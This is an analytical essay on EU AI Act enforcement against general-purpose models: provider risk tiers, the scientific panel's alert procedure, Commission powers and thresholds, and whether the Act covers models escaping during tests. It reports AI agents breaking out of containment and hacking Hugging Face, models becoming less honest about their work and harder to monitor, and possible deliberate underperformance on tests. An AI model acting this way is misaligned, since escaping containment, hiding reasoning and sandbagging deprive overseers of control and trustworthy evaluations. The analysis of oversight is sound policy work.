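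OpenAI based its decision on how the model behaved, and did not need proof that the model had harmed anyone or could do something new. A tier based only on capabilities might have missed this behaviour, since a model can become less honest about its work without becoming any better at hacking or biology. The decision is a good reason to use the Code's option to include a model's tendencies in the tiers, at least for loss of control.

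OpenAI has not always stopped when it saw warning signs. As Martino Lena describes, it released GPT-6 Astra although monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. The company relied mainly on the model's underlying alignment and said it would not accept a further loss of its ability to monitor that reasoning. Both decisions may be reasonable, but outsiders would struggle to say what rule explains both.

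A provider can also delay before seeing any bad result. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no specific incident or concern prompted the delay, and that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Its share price rose by almost 16% that day, which suggests that investors didn't panic, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

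Published frameworks differ in how they set limits. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code's rule on whether to proceed. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two main levels, "high" and "critical", and requires safeguards before release for any model that reaches "high". Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests designed to flag a model before it reaches a critical level, which in effect creates a safety margin. In August 2025 xAI set a target of having its model answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information. This rate is an easy way to measure how well the safeguards work, but it doesn't show how dangerous the answers are when the safeguards fail.

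Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported in July that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work corresponds to the Code.

### Should companies set their own limits?

The most serious objection to this procedure is that the company that profits from releasing a model also decides how much risk is acceptable, while the people who would suffer from a biological attack or a blackout have no say in where the tier is set. CSET noted in 2025 that hardly any developers had defined their acceptable level of risk, and that commercial interests could easily interfere with caution.

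CSET sees some protection in the requirement to define tiers beforehand, since a company then can't relax its standards just because a launch is approaching. The protection is limited, because the Code lets signatories update their frameworks and requires them to keep them current. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July, though a new version isn't necessarily laxer. A signatory can change a tier, but it can't do so secretly, because it must record how and why it changed its framework and send the update to the AI Office within five business days.

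Defenders of the Code can reply that signatories must justify their limits to a regulator. Measure 4.1 requires them to explain how their tiers ensure that the risks are acceptable, so a company can't comply just by following its own lax rules. The AI Office can now enforce the duties behind the Code and, as Mätzler reports, has begun requesting information from providers.

The reply is convincing about careless or inconsistent decisions. If a company's tests have always understated its models' abilities and it still sets a safety margin of zero, officials can see the mistake without taking a view on how much risk society should accept. The same goes for a company that ignores its own risk tier.

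This argument is less convincing when a company reasons consistently but tolerates high risk. Neither the Act nor the Code defines "acceptable". Martino Lena argues that providers also keep considerable discretion over what counts as an adequate justification, and that more testing won't settle questions such as when a company has tested enough. The AI Office might think the risk tier a company accepts is far too high and still find it difficult to say which requirement the company has broken.

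Regulators in some older industries avoid this by setting the limit themselves. Aircraft makers, for example, have to show that a catastrophic failure of a system should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. They can show this because engineers know how often individual parts fail and can combine the figures. Nobody has comparable figures for AI models, so a legal limit of one in a million a year would look strict but be almost impossible to check.

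Several proposals fall between a fixed limit and the company's own judgement. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to list the points at which providers make value judgements, such as how to score refusals, and require them to explain each choice. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for laws on risk assessment and testing, and for external evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators. It also matters who within the company takes the decision, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist on this.

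The AI Office can compare providers before any of these reforms are made, because it receives every signatory's framework unredacted, along with the reports on individual models. If one provider's cyber tier starts at 50% on a certain kind of test and another's starts at 80%, the Office can ask the second to explain the difference.

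## What can the scientific panel do with incomplete evidence?

In their reports to the AI Office, providers describe what they looked for, but even a thorough report can miss a danger. The scientific panel can warn the Office about such a danger before anyone has proved it exists.

### Sixty experts

Under *Article 68*, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the panel's tasks include alerting the AI Office to possible systemic risks, helping to develop tests and advising on which models to classify as having systemic risk. Members may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the practical rules.

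The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required candidates to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, ranging from testing models to measuring compute. One area was "emergent systemic risks", such as deceptive behaviour and self-replication, so the Commission was looking for people who study harms with little or no track record.

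Applications to join the scientific panel closed in September 2025, and the Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). By then the systemic-risk duties had applied for ten months. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed.

At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of an EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. On the European Commission's published list, 49 of the 60 members are nationals of these countries, one more than the minimum. The others include the Canadian Yoshua Bengio and several Americans and Britons. Most members work at universities. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair, though the Commission makes the formal appointments.

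During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They also publish a declaration of interests, which covers jobs, consultancy, investments, and research funding for themselves or their institution over the previous five years. Past ties don't disqualify anyone. Miles Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2024.

### How an alert works

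The panel can send a qualified alert on either of two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. It must have "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 for classification as a model with systemic risk. The procedure has six steps:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert, which they can do at any time without asking the AI Office. The Commission may appoint a rapporteur, the member who leads the work, and two contributors. If at least three members want a public hearing with companies or other outsiders, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one.
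2. They write the alert. It must give a contact point at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, along with anything else the panel considers relevant.
3. The panel votes. An alert needs a majority of all members, so at least 31 of the 60 must support it.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, where it can later correct or withdraw it.
5. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to use its powers, which include demanding information and testing the model. It can ask for more details first, and the two weeks start only once the alert is complete.
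6. If the Office acts, it first informs the member states' AI Board, and three panel members then advise on the measures. If it doesn't act, it closes the alert.

Recital 163 describes alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 allows the Commission to use its powers without requiring it to. Officials must consider an alert and reach a decision, but they can decide to do nothing. The implementing regulation doesn't require them to give reasons for closing an alert, although they must give reasons when they refuse the panel's requests for information.

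An alert still makes some measures easier to justify. Under Article 92, officials may test a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert on the first ground, and they can appoint panel members to do the testing. An alert can also lead to designation. The designation rule mentions only alerts on the first ground, although the second ground is the one about classification. This looks like a drafting slip, and it matters little because the Commission can designate a model without any alert.

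### Asking for a provider's data

The panel can base an alert on published research, company reports or its members' own tests of models they can use. But companies hold some of the most important evidence, and the panel cannot demand it directly. It has to ask the Commission, which "may" then request it from the provider under Article 91 of the AI Act.

An appointed rapporteur must make the request, with the support of at least 20 members, a third of the panel. The rapporteur has to show that the panel can't do its task without the information and is asking for no more than it needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to weigh the request against the provider's interest in protecting its trade secrets.

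Panel members can start work on an alert by themselves, but they seem to need the Commission to appoint a rapporteur before they can ask for a provider's data. If the provider supplies the data, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see them. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 of the members voting for it would be relying on their colleagues' account of the data.

The restriction is reasonable because details of how a model helps with weapons are dangerous in themselves and are more likely to leak from sixty people than from three. But members who are already sceptical may not vote for an alert without seeing those details.

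### Suspecting something definite

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The panel needs grounds that it can write down, but it doesn't have to think that the risk is more likely than not to exist. A low standard makes sense because a mistaken alert takes up some of officials' time and leads to nothing worse than questions or tests, unless those reveal a problem. Frequent false alarms would do more harm, because officials would stop taking the panel seriously.

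The requirement that the suspected risk be "concrete" is more demanding. "Concrete" more plausibly means specific enough to check than close to happening. On this reading, the panel has to name a model, a type of harm and a way the model could cause it. If the panel had to wait until harm was close, its alerts would often come too late for the investigations they are supposed to start.

Suspecting a risk is different from expecting the harm. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. If it can, there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses it to start an outbreak. The chance of an outbreak is then

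0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002,

or 0.2% a year. The panel could properly send an alert, since it has reason to suspect a definite risk, even though it is almost certain that no outbreak will happen this year.

A novel harm can qualify if there is some sign of it. Few people would have predicted how OpenAI's agents organised the Hugging Face break-in. But once testers have seen a model do something similar, the panel can describe the behaviour and explain what harm it might lead to, even if nobody has seen it cause damage. A danger that nobody can yet describe would not qualify, much as EU courts reject purely hypothetical risks.

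Diffuse harms are harder to cover in an alert. For example, doctors might gradually lose the ability to diagnose patients without AI. There is some evidence of this from Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, who reported in 2025 on colonoscopies that experienced Polish doctors performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of them before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22% afterwards. That tool wasn't a general-purpose model. Even if researchers found the same effect with chatbots, an alert has to concern "a general-purpose AI model", while doctors may use several. The panel could probably send an alert if most hospitals relied on one model. Otherwise it would have to show what each model contributed, which may be impossible.

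The same problem arises with industry-wide trends. If many companies' models become harder to monitor, any one model might not stand out from the rest. The panel can still advise the AI Office about the trend in an ordinary opinion, but the two-week deadline applies only to alerts.

The second ground avoids some of this because the panel doesn't have to identify any harm. The panel only needs reason to suspect that a model is capable or influential enough for the top group. For example, a small model that learned from a larger one might match the best models on several tests despite its low training compute. If the Commission then designated it, the provider would have to look for the risks that the panel couldn't identify. This doesn't help with the largest models, which are already in the top group and are probably the most likely source of new dangers.

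### What a majority vote leaves out

A majority vote shows how many members are suspicious, but not how strong their suspicions are or who holds them. This matters because the panel's expertise is varied and only a few members specialize in biology.

Suppose 25 members think there is a 40% chance that a model poses a serious risk and the other 35 put it at 2%. If everyone considers 10% enough for suspicion, the alert fails by 25 votes to 35. Yet the average estimate is

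(25 × 40% + 35 × 2%) / 60 ≈ 18%,

well above the level at which every member would support an alert.

Under the Commission's 2000 guidelines, officials should take account of credible minority views, but a minority of the panel can't issue an alert, however expert it is. The 25 could still ask for the provider's data, since a request needs only 20 supporters, and that data might persuade some of the others. Members can also defer to the specialists among them, as scientists often do outside their own field.

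If a small group could send an alert by itself, the panel would catch more real dangers but also raise more false alarms. The Commission required a majority because of the consequences an alert could have for the provider, according to a recital of the implementing regulation.

### Comparison with the European Food Safety Authority

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks from food, animal feed and pesticides for the EU. Like the scientific panel, its scientists have to give advice based on incomplete evidence, but they work under quite different conditions.

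| | AI Act scientific panel | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions? | Mostly the AI Office, though members can start alerts and other work | The Commission, the European Parliament, member states or EFSA itself |
| Who has the data? | Providers, and partly the AI Office | For products that need approval, the applicant must give its studies to EFSA |
| What becomes public? | Opinions and recommendations, apart from secrets; the rules don't mention alerts | Opinions, agendas, minutes and most of the applicants' studies |
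| How do the rules treat dissent? | The implementing regulation has no rule on minority opinions | EFSA must publish minority opinions |
| How do the experts express uncertainty? | No prescribed form | EFSA has detailed guidance, including a scale of probabilities |
| Who decides what to do? | The Commission, which also helps run the panel | The Commission and member states, separately from EFSA |

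The most important difference is in access to data. A company needs approval to sell a new pesticide, so missing studies delay its product. An AI provider can release its model without the panel's agreement, and the model stays on the market while the panel tries to get any data it lacks.

EFSA also has more developed ways of stating what it doesn't know. On its scale, "likely" means a probability of 66% to 90%, so readers can tell how confident its experts are and later check how often they were right. When it concluded in 2015 that the weedkiller glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people, it recorded that one national expert disagreed. The AI panel could adopt similar practices in its rules of procedure, but its secretariat would have to agree.

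The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety either. Although it gives no probabilities, this would be a sensible way for the EU's scientific panel to write an alert. The factual part would explain why the panel suspects a risk, and the part about what might happen would explain why the risk matters.

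EFSA's openness is more routine. For the *132nd Plenary meeting of the Scientific Committee*, held in September 2026, it promised an agenda a few days before the meeting and minutes a few days after. For the AI panel, the Future of Life Institute had asked the Commission to require publication of qualified alerts with identifying details removed. The final rules require the secretariat to publish opinions and recommendations but don't mention alerts. An alert is arguably a kind of opinion, but if the Commission disagrees, it can close an alert without the public learning that it existed.

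Some secrecy is reasonable while officials are investigating, since an alert might describe a weakness that criminals could exploit. There is less reason for secrecy once the provider has fixed the problem or officials have dismissed it. The Office could then publish a short summary, as software companies often do after fixing a security flaw.

In both cases, scientists assess the risk and public authorities decide what to do, as the court in *Pfizer* required. But EFSA is a separate agency with its own staff, whereas the AI panel depends on the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre for its secretariat. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest and has to agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The AI Office therefore helps to organise the panel whose warnings it receives. This makes it easier for scientists and officials to talk to each other, but could make members reluctant to send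 a warning that officials don't want.

### What the panel has done so far

The panel had existed for about six weeks when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. They discussed the loss-of-control incidents, the growing difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

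The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to report every case of a model breaching containment and say whether it had affected the EU. They also had to explain how they had since changed their risk assessment and security, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

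The question about every breach is a good use of the panel, because Anthropic's late discovery of its own break-ins showed that a company may not know of an incident until it looks.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. Members discussed the scope of their first work on testing, cyber risk, CBRN risks, loss of control, and manipulation and "socio-technical risks". They could also propose other topics.

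No qualified alert from the panel is publicly known. The Commission's account of the November meeting doesn't mention one, but this is weak evidence that none was issued, because the rules don't clearly require the Commission to publish alerts. An alert about the summer's incidents would have achieved little, since the companies had already disclosed them and the AI Office was already asking questions. A better test of the panel's power to issue alerts will be a danger that officials have overlooked or would prefer to leave alone.

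### Is the panel independent, balanced and well resourced?

Long before the Commission chose the panel's members, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that AI companies had invested heavily in universities to gain indirect influence over regulators. It asked the Commission to examine every candidate carefully.

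As worded, the ban on employment and contracts covers only the expert's own ties. A company's grant to the expert's university department need not disqualify the expert, although the form includes a question about such grants. Outsiders can at least look for patterns in the published declarations. A complete ban on past or indirect links would exclude many of the people who know how these models work, since much of the relevant research takes place in companies or with their funding.

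Other critics fear a different bias. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reported that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism, a movement that puts great weight on preventing global catastrophes. The competing tradition gives priority to human rights. His report covered officials and predated the panel, but one can ask the same question about the panel's members. One member, Mantas Mazeika, works for the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation (CAIS, 2026). The independence rule covers ties to AI providers but not to campaigning organisations.

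The panel also includes specialists in law, ethics and misinformation, and the call for candidates listed discrimination and fundamental rights among its subjects. But most of the eight areas concerned testing, security and technical risk. The selection probably favours the four specified risks, which is defensible for a body that deals with the most capable models. It makes the panel less likely to notice discrimination or the erosion of professional skills, which are also the hardest harms to fit into an alert.

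Some members will help enforce rules they helped write. Matthias Samwald, whose appointment MedUni Vienna announced, co-led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. Bengio also helped draft it, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. Both know the subject and the Code very well, and each has only one of 60 votes. But agreement between the Code, the safety report and the two expert panels that a risk is serious is weaker confirmation than it appears, because some of the same people were involved in each.

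Resources may be the larger problem. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Panel members have other jobs. The Commission pays them as rapporteurs or contributors only for tasks the AI Office requests, so they apparently aren't paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

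To issue an alert, somebody has to collect the evidence, write it up and persuade 30 colleagues. This work is manageable because an alert doesn't have to prove anything, and a member with a university laboratory may already have relevant results. Paying for the work whenever, say, ten members ask for it would cost the Commission little, and the panel would then depend less on the AI Office to decide which suspicions are worth pursuing.

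## How much evidence does the Commission need before it acts against a model?

The AI Office decides whether to act on a qualified alert, and it can also act without one. The Commission mostly needs more evidence for harsher steps, but the Act's wording is loose where one would expect it to be strictest.

| Step | Legal basis | What the Commission needs |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Article 91 | A need to check compliance |
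| Evaluate the model | Article 92 | Insufficient answers, or a wish to investigate systemic risks |
| Demand safeguards | Article 93(1)(b) | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Article 93(1)(c) | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
| Give an emergency order | Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act |
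| Fine the provider | Article 101 | An intentional or negligent breach |

### Asking questions

Under Article 91, the European Commission may ask a provider for the documents it has to keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for other information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach or a danger first. In its request, it must give the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and by when, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

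The main limit on the Commission's requests for information is that the information must be "necessary". A provider could refuse to hand over its plans for a corporate takeover, but could hardly refuse to explain how it chose its safety margins. The low threshold is sensible because providers hold most of the evidence. If officials needed proof of a danger before they could ask about it, they would mostly learn of dangers only after they had become public.

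### Testing the model

The European Commission needs no specific evidence that a model classified as having systemic risk is dangerous before testing it. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model for two reasons, after consulting the AI Board. It can investigate systemic risks, whether or not the scientific panel has sent an alert. It can also check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if it has first asked the provider for information under Article 91 and the answers were insufficient.

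*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, says that the Commission may demand the model's weights, source code, access to the servers and anything else the provider's own employees can reach for testing. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers do, because the provider could otherwise see which tasks they use and train its next model to do well on them.

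### Demanding safeguards

The threshold is much higher when the Commission wants a provider to change something. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may require safeguards only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".

The Commission needs a "substantiated" concern, which means one backed by findings it can cite. It doesn't have to show that anyone has used the model to cause harm, or even that harm is likely. It would probably have enough evidence if the Office's testers watched a model guide beginners through most of the steps in making a toxin, but probably not if they couldn't tell whether the model had failed or was deliberately underperforming.

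Doubt therefore favours the provider when the Commission acts against a model, but it counts against a signatory under the Code, which lets a signatory proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If a test is inconclusive, the Office would do better to ask how the provider made that determination than to demand safeguards itself.

The concern must also come from an evaluation under Article 92. Suppose a university team publishes convincing evidence that a model helps people attack hospitals. The Commission can't require a filter based on that paper alone. It has to test the model first, though it could do so fairly quickly by repeating the team's experiment.

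Another gap in Article 93 concerns the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. The Commission may order providers to comply with the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54 without finding any risk, but Article 55 isn't listed. On the wording, the Commission can't simply order a provider to carry out a risk assessment it has skipped, though it can fine the provider for that or evaluate the model itself.

Before the Commission issues an order, the Office may start a formal conversation with the provider, called a "structured dialogue". The provider can avoid the order by offering commitments during this dialogue, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. This suits cases with little evidence, because the two sides can agree on a safeguard without settling how dangerous the model is.

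### Taking a model off the market

The Act sets no separate evidential threshold for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, only the general condition at the start of Article 93 that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can require a mitigation such as a filter, but not before it can have the model removed from the market.

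The legislators may have left out a systemic-risk threshold because the power covers all general-purpose models, including those without systemic risk. The Commission might use the power against a company that persistently refuses to document its model, and a systemic-risk threshold would make no sense in such a case.

If the Commission wants a model withdrawn because it is dangerous, a court would probably require at least as much evidence as it would for safeguards. EU law generally requires authorities to choose the least burdensome measure that works, and the Commission would struggle to show that safeguards would not be enough if it had never examined the model. Recital 164, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, leaves the question open because it links safeguards to "identified systemic risks" but mentions withdrawal without any condition.

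The evidence needed to show that a measure is "necessary" depends on the alternatives. Suppose a model might enable €10 billion of damage. A filter costing €20 million would prevent 90% of it, and a withdrawal costing €300 million would prevent all of it. Each measure costs the same whether or not the danger is real. If it is real, withdrawal prevents €1 billion more damage than the filter, but it costs €280 million more, so it is the better choice only if the probability of danger exceeds 28%. If no filter works, withdrawal is worthwhile when that probability exceeds 3%. No fixed threshold would be right in both cases, which is perhaps the best argument for the vague wording.

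Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general law on product checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to reply. In urgent cases, it can act first and hear the provider afterwards. The Commission therefore can't have a model withdrawn on an unexplained suspicion, although Article 93 doesn't specify how strong the explanation must be.

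Withdrawal also has a practical limit, because a company that has published its model's weights can stop distributing them but can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

### Acting in an emergency

The Commission's fastest way to stop a model comes from the implementing regulation rather than the AI Act itself. The regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. There must also be a "prima facie" infringement, meaning that the provider seems at first sight to have broken the law.

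The Commission can use this power without an evaluation, and a risk of damage is enough. In that respect, it is the Commission's most precautionary power. But its use also depends on the provider's conduct. If a provider searched for risks properly and missed one, the Commission might have no infringement to act on, however alarming the risk.

Competition law has a similar power with a stricter test. According to the law firm Houthoff's *A rare show of force*, the Commission must show both an apparent infringement and a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission had used the power only twice this century, in 2001 and 2019, before using it against Meta in a case about AI. The General Court suspended the 2001 order, which probably helped discourage the Commission from trying again until 2019.

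Providers could challenge the new power on the more basic ground that the legislators did not grant it. In competition law and the EU's laws on online platforms, the legislators granted the power to order interim measures. Here the Commission wrote it into its own implementing regulation, using provisions of the Act that let it arrange evaluations and proceedings for fines. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* described an earlier draft as creating no new substantive obligations, which is true, but a power to block a product is more than a procedural detail. The Commission can reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only lets it do so sooner. No court has ruled on this yet.

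### Fining the provider

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

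To fine a provider, the Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently breached its duties, ignored a request, gave misleading information, refused access to a model or disobeyed an order under Article 93. The Commission does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, so it could fine the provider of a harmless model for lying about its tests.

The Commission needs strong proof of the breach itself. When it fines companies in competition cases, EU judges give them the benefit of the doubt, and the judges would probably do the same for model providers. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. It also gets access to the documents behind the findings, though only outside lawyers and experts may see some of them in full.

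Foreseeability matters again under the negligence requirement. A company has a good defence if it overlooked a danger that no competent expert would have expected, but not if it ignored a competitor's published warning.

### Can the precautionary principle lower the threshold?

If the Office evaluates a model and finds worrying signs, but not enough for "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission might argue that the precautionary principle lets it demand safeguards anyway.

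The closest case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Fidenato and Others* (2017). In April 2013 Italy asked the Commission for an emergency ban on growing MON 810, a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised in 1998, and sent it studies by two Italian research institutes. The Commission saw no urgency but asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to check the studies. Italy imposed its own ban in July without waiting for EFSA's findings. In September EFSA reported that the studies contained no new scientific evidence to justify the ban. Italian prosecutors charged Giorgio Fidenato and two other farmers with growing the maize despite the ban.

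EU law on genetically modified food allows emergency measures where it is "evident" that a product is "likely to constitute a serious risk". The more permissive general food law allows provisional measures when an assessment has identified "the possibility of harmful effects" but scientists remain uncertain. The Italian court asked whether this broader idea of precaution could justify a ban that did not meet the stricter test. Advocate General Michal Bobek advised that it could not.

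The Court of Justice agreed. Governments can't use the precautionary principle to avoid the strict conditions for an emergency measure, as Corcione (2018) explains in *Emergency Measures Against GMOs Between Harmonizing and De-harmonizing Trends*. According to a press release by the Court of Justice of the European Union (2017), Bobek considered the strict rule itself "a concrete articulation of the precautionary principle" for genetically modified food, meaning that the legislators had already decided how cautious to be.

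The same reasoning applies to the Commission's power to demand safeguards. The legislators chose "serious and substantiated concern" as the threshold, and a general principle should not lower it to "some concern". This reasoning is much weaker for withdrawal, which has no specific threshold.

The analogy is also limited because *Fidenato* concerned a national government acting in a field that the EU had largely taken over. The law professor Geert van Calster attributes the ruling to this in his blog post *Now you see me, now you don't* (2017). Under the AI Act, the Commission itself would be acting, so judges would not have to worry about 27 countries imposing different bans.

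The maize had also passed a full official assessment before it could be sold, which was one of the Court's reasons for setting a higher threshold for a later ban. AI models don't need official approval before release, and providers assess the risks of their own models, so the Commission may be the first public body to examine those risks. That is a good reason to treat "serious and substantiated" as a less strict test than the one for approved maize.

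In an earlier case about the same maize, the Court required new and reliable evidence of a "significant risk" that "clearly jeopardises" health or the environment. Corcione objects that requiring such strong proof makes it hard to distinguish a risk from harm that has already happened. If judges applied this standard to AI models, the Commission could probably act on cyberattacks but hardly ever on permanent loss of control. But the Court also said the precautionary principle should guide how judges read the conditions. The Commission can rely on that principle when the meaning of "substantiated" is in doubt, as long as it has some evidence to interpret.

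### How closely would judges check the science?

Judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines under Article 101, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. They would be more restrained in reviewing an order to add safeguards or withdraw a model and, as in *Pfizer*, would normally overturn the Commission's complex scientific judgements only for a manifest error.

The EU courts closely examine how an authority reached its judgement. In 1991 the Court of Justice annulled a customs decision about a university's electron microscope because the experts advising the Commission did not know enough about the fields in which the university would use it. In 2018 the General Court struck down most of the EU's restrictions on the insecticide fipronil because the Commission had not examined the costs and benefits of acting.

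The judges sometimes examine the science more closely. In 2022 the General Court annulled the EU's classification of some titanium dioxide powders as a suspected carcinogen because the EU's experts had used an unsuitable density for clumped particles when they assessed a study on rats. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2025.

A provider would therefore have a better chance of succeeding by challenging the evaluation than by arguing that its model is safe. If the Commission demanded safeguards because of a test score that counted refusals as successes, the provider would ask why the testers had counted them that way. The Commission could win that argument if it had a good reason, but it might lose if nobody in the Office had noticed the choice.

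In *Gowan*, the Court accepted immature test methods as part of the case for restricting a fungicide, so such methods don't necessarily help the provider. But when the methods are immature, the Commission must explain what a test can and can't measure.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission started with its mildest power. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thinks understates their significance. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), published on the Spanish website TIC's en la Web, more than 30 providers received requests. Some concerned safety and others copyright and transparency. The Office paid particular attention to companies that had stayed out of earlier voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data.

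Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the safety questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. The questions concern companies' practices and don't presuppose that any particular model is dangerous.

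The Commission's public tone was sharper. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". The words "extreme cases" are not in Article 93, so his use of them suggests that the Commission, too, sees withdrawal as a last resort.

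The Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, and both companies then received requests about the summer's break-ins. In November the Commission asked both for more, and was still assessing the replies in early December. As far as is publicly known, it had not yet evaluated a model under its new powers, ordered a safeguard or fined anyone.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

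The two companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply, however strong the evidence is. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market or enters service, and the models broke out during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified whether this exclusion applies as the central legal question in the investigation.

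Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, considers the exclusion very clear. In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he says it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. He thinks the legislators never imagined such escapes.

An unnamed Commission official said that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. That comparison shows why one might want the Act to apply, but it is weak support for the claim that it does. The Act's exclusion for testing ends when a model is placed on the market or put into service, and breaking into a company's servers is neither.

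Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing "in real world conditions", but that doesn't help the Commission much either. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI had planned the opposite.

A better argument starts from Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use. If everything before release were irrelevant, it is hard to see why the legislators included the word "development". Scannell's side can answer that Article 2 limits the whole Act, including Article 55. On that reading, "development" could still refer to flaws that arise in training and cause harm later, or to further work on a model that is already on sale.

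Whether the exclusion for testing before release applies may differ by model. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, so to rely on the exclusion it would have to argue that the version it was testing was a different model, or that it had not yet placed Sol on the EU market. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU. The case for the exclusion looks much stronger for the unreleased research model, which did most of the hacking.

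The dispute matters less for the Commission's questions than for any penalty. Both companies sell models in the EU, and a break-in during testing is evidence of how well they manage risks and secure their systems generally. The Commission can ask about it for that purpose even if Scannell is right.

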